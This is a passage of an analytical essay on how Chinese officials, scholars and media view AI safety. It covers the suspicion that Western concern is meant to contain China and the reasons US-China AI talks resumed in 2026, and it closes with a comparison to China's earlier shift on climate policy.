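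The association that represents Chinese AI safety abroad also gives no single group of researchers much power. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that a coalition lets the government promote several experts without choosing between institutions competing for the role. As a result, the proponents stay visible, but none of them speaks for the state.

Their position could improve. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that the science ministry coordinated China's national AI plan after its launch in 2017, while the Cyberspace Administration had only a marginal role. Less than a decade later, the administration is one of the strongest bodies in the field. Influence can also come through the press. Matt Sheehan's research describes academics, journalists and company researchers absorbing foreign debates about AI and passing ideas on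 to regulators, so the readers of AI Era may have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi's July speech put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. Advocates of talks may have helped, but Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face had also given the leadership new reasons to act. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Sheehan says that Americans fit each new incident into a story about approaching general intelligence, while China's leaders consider the evidence without that conclusion in mind. If so, a well-documented accident will probably persuade them more than a philosophical argument about superintelligence.

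Xi's speech also shows that accepting the danger does not remove the suspicion. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) points out that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and in the same speech opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is what Beijing accuses Washington of when it restricts technology. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks the remaining task is to persuade officials that AI safety is not a way of holding China back. The proponents' first two replies, which argue that the danger is real, do little to ease the suspicion of an official who already accepts that it is. The other two, about the terms of talks and American conduct, are more relevant.

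### Why the talks went ahead

The two governments resumed official talks on AI eight days after Amodei's essay and agreed within two weeks of the essay to continue them, while Chinese state media were still attacking him. This could be a success for the proponents, but there are at least three other explanations.

One explanation is that the summer's incidents had given both governments a reason to talk. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit agenda. The channel for reporting incidents fits this explanation well, because it addresses the kind of confusion that followed the Hugging Face attack.

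Another possible explanation for the timing of the talks is that leaders want something to announce when they meet. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, and two days before Amodei's essay, Thorbecke wrote that it might begin that month. The dispute over the slowdown therefore does little to explain why the talks began when they did. Beijing was also unusually polite about Trump's new name for AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term.

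China also risked little by joining the talks, since neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had rejected Amodei's plan, so China could meet Trump's officials without appearing to accept it. Beijing did not have to decide whether the containment claim was true, because nothing proposed in the talks would have held China back.

These explanations are compatible, and the first is close to what proponents have been arguing. But if shared interest is the main reason, we would expect officials to meet between summits and settle details such as which incidents to report, whereas if summit diplomacy is the main reason, we would expect friendly statements when the presidents meet and little in between. So far the record fits summit diplomacy better. After the Shenzhen summit Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but according to jacquesthibs, China's own account was short and added little detail.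 There is still no public sign of the November round.

At the least, Beijing did not treat the containment claim as a reason to stay away from talks. Even the Global Times, which had called Amodei's plan a Cold War playbook, published *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) six days after his essay. The article cites a poll at a Yale event in which 93 per cent of the chief executives present considered AI safety threats real, and argues that no country can deal with such risks alone. This is very close to what the Chinese advocates of talks argue. But the article is in English, so it is better evidence of what the newspaper wanted foreigners to hear than of what Chinese readers believe.

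### What the proponents may be unable to say

The proponents have the same problem of audience. Xiao, Fu and Cai have made much of their case in English, for readers who mostly don't suspect that Western safety concern is meant to contain China. Their essays can influence American officials, and Chinese officials may read them too, but the people who commented on Liu's blog are unlikely to see them.

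When proponents of talks appear in Chinese state media, they often criticise Washington. Xiao's remarks about Amodei's commercial motives are an example. This could help them, because a scholar who agrees that the chip controls are unfair is harder to dismiss as naive about Americans. It could also strengthen the belief that Western safety concern is meant to contain China, if readers remember the criticism and forget the case for talks. There is no evidence on which effect is larger, and the proponents may simply believe the criticism.

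No proponent seems to have told a Chinese audience plainly that American safety concern is mostly sincere. Proponents may not believe it, as Cai's comments on chip controls suggest in her case. They may believe it but think it unimportant, since good terms in an agreement would protect China whether or not the Americans are sincere. Or they may believe it but think that saying so would damage their careers.

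Silence is informative only when we would otherwise expect someone to speak. Chinese scientists can evidently discuss loss of control and even human extinction, because Zeng and others have done so in major outlets. If most of their colleagues say nothing about these dangers, that is weak evidence that they are less worried. We can infer less when they don't defend an American company's motives. Hu Xijin could write that Amodei sincerely fears AI, but he did so in an article attacking Amodei, and a scholar who said it to recommend talks would be taking a greater risk.

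The silence of the wider public is equally hard to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate about AI in China is quiet because of control, not consent. If so, the silence doesn't show that people support talks, as proponents might assume, or that they have no fear of AI, as sceptics might.

An earlier argument in China shows how hard it can be to tell whether critics have been persuaded or have only stopped speaking. Chan (2026) recalls in *How China became climate-pilled* that some Chinese commentators used to call climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy", a Western plan to slow China's development. The claim was never mainstream, but it closely resembles the containment claim about AI safety. In 2006, a four-year study by twelve government agencies found that climate change was already threatening China's food supply. Five years later,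 Beijing made clean technology a central part of its economic plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped.

Chan concludes that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in China rather than a foreign demand. His comparison suggests that a Chinese government study of AI accidents might help the proponents more than another essay about American intentions. But the comparison is imperfect, because clean technology gave China a large export industry, and it is less clear what China could sell by making AI safer. Chan also acknowledges that the authorities may have censored the conspiracy theory. If the containment claim also disappeared from Chinese media, outsiders would not know whether its supporters had changed their minds or been censored.
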